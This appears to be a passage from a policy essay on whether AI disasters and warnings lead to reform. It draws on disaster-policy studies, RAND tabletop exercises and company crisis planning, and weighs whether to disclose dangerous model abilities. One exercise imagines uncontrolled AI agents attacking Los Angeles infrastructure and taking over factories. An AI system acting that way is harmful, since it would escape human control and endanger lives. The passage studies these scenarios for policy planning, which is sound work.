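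In *Recalibrating Risk*, another presentation from the project, Wiener (2014) adds that an accident may cause more scandal in a safer society. If so, a steady run of small AI incidents could make a larger one less shocking.

Studies that start from a list of disasters avoid part of the selection problem. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) examined 85 countries that had scored themselves from 1 to 5 on their progress in 22 disaster-prevention activities. They compared disasters in 2007–2011 with changes in the scores up to 2015. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters improved no more than the others and, if anything, slightly less.

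The finding is evidence against the idea that a big enough shock produces reform on its own. But a government that has just suffered a flood may rate itself more harshly, and four years may be too short for new policies to appear. The public also has no company to blame for a storm or an earthquake.

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007), the economist Matthew Kahn studied how members of the House of Representatives voted after Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. He compared 15 votes tied to these disasters with other environmental votes in the same years. On average, members were less likely to take the pro-environment side on the votes tied to disasters. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to shift toward the pro-environment side.

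A UCLA summary, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), gives Kahn's explanation for the drop in pro-green votes, which is that environmentalists used the public's alarm to propose more ambitious bills and moderates rejected them. But regulation did not shrink after any of the five disasters, and it grew considerably after Love Canal.

Two votes on November 29, 1979, eight months after Three Mile Island, show that a bill's ambition can affect whether it passes. The House rejected a six-month halt to new reactor permits by 254 votes to 135, but voted 217 to 161 to make the nuclear regulator report which reactors met its safety rules. Kahn's data came from an environmental group's list of key votes, which left out a 350 to 10 vote for more money to train inspectors. His results could therefore be missing measures that almost everyone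 supported, which would make Congress look more divided than it was.

### Rehearsing an AI disaster

Nobody has data on how governments respond to AI disasters, but officials have rehearsed a few. RAND ran 52 short exercises using nine scenarios in about a year, according to Girven, who works on the program. Players usually act as senior American officials advising the president.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, players did not know who was responsible. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI that nobody controlled,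 they wanted to work with China immediately to stop the AI from spreading. They could not prepare to confront China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

Players then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were taking over factories. All four groups wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis. They also looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. In every group, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefense.

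In another scenario, players learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to build AGI within a year. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who had received the same briefing wanted different responses. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

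*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which a total of 119 participants responded to the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. They too were divided, in this case over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better monitoring for outbreaks, which would help with either approach.

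These discussions lasted about two hours, and the players faced no consequences if they were wrong. About two-thirds of the 50 players in the Los Angeles scenario were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Real officials would face angry voters, and an uncontrolled AI might not be identified within a week. The exercises are better evidence of which facts would change officials' minds than of what a president would do.

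AI companies are rehearsing too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on October 9 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the political backlash after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

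Company planners expected Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly and to run into difficulties, including the economy's dependence on AI investment. Executives saw no chance of passing regulation before a catastrophe, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to afterward. That could give Congress a workable bill when it needed one. But Kefauver drafted his bill against the drug industry's wishes. If the only bill ready after an AI disaster comes from the companies it would regulate, it may protect them more than the public.

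### Do warnings help on balance?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to misread or waste most warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they contrast AI companies with NASA, which lost three astronauts in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could work out the probable cause of the fire and redesign the spacecraft. AI developers cannot find a faulty part in a model, so they retrain it until the bad behavior becomes rare, which may leave the cause in place.

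Their other example is weaker now than when they wrote it in August 2025. They pointed out that even a pandemic that might have started in a laboratory had not led governments to ban the riskiest virus research. The American funding ban of July 2026 shows that a warning can affect policy after seeming wasted for years.

Some campaigners think attention alone can move policy. They believe most people would care about the danger if they understood it, so a public statement or a harmless incident could be enough. The 1978 ban on CFC sprays suggests that governments can act on a scientific warning before a disaster. Politicians would also have a personal reason to act, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. But leaders knew in 1945 that atomic bombs could destroy their own capitals, and they still failed to agree on international control.

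A third view is that the effect of a warning depends on what people already believe. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe put the chance at about 0.1%. A series of AI disasters that ended with 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage would have raised their estimate to only about 0.25%. This suggests that one event would not bring skeptics into agreement with people who are more worried. It does not prove that the skeptics would ignore the evidence, because they may have expected such disasters to make governments act in time.

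This third view fits the evidence best. Predd and colleagues' players drew opposite conclusions from the same news because they had different fears, and the thalidomide story helped pass a law that Kefauver had been working on for years. This view also explains how Yudkowsky and Soares can doubt that shocks make people more sensible and still think that politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a shock to get the ban.

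### Should people keep warnings quiet?

Fear that alarm will speed up a race or lead to bad laws is a poor reason to keep quiet about a dangerous ability discovered in a model. Suppose that publishing has a 30% chance of provoking a response that raises the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and a 40% chance of provoking one that lowers it by two. On average, publishing lowers the risk by 0.2 points. If the two chances are swapped, it raises the risk by the same amount, and nobody can estimate the chances well enough to tell which case applies.

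Disclosure also has benefits that do not depend on politics. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records and find more break-ins. After Chernobyl, Soviet officials did not promptly tell everyone in the contaminated areas to stop giving children fresh milk, which contained radioactive iodine. Thousands of people exposed as children or teenagers later developed thyroid cancer. Most survived, but an early warning could have prevented many of the cases.

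Secrecy can help. In 1940, American physicists kept quiet about how well pure graphite worked in a reactor, and this may have slowed Germany's nuclear program. But secrecy can also alert a rival. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the United States was trying to build a bomb and urged Stalin to start a Soviet program.

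People can often announce a danger without publishing the details that would help someone exploit it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a similar problem with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed model for cyberattacks. The officials found that specific, practical advice for the organizations most at risk was more useful than a broad warning or silence.

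The officials also had to rely on what the model's developer chose to tell them. A developer that fears lawsuits or lost sales can easily persuade itself that the public would overreact. An independent investigator, like the one that examines American plane crashes, would be better suited to decide which details to withhold.
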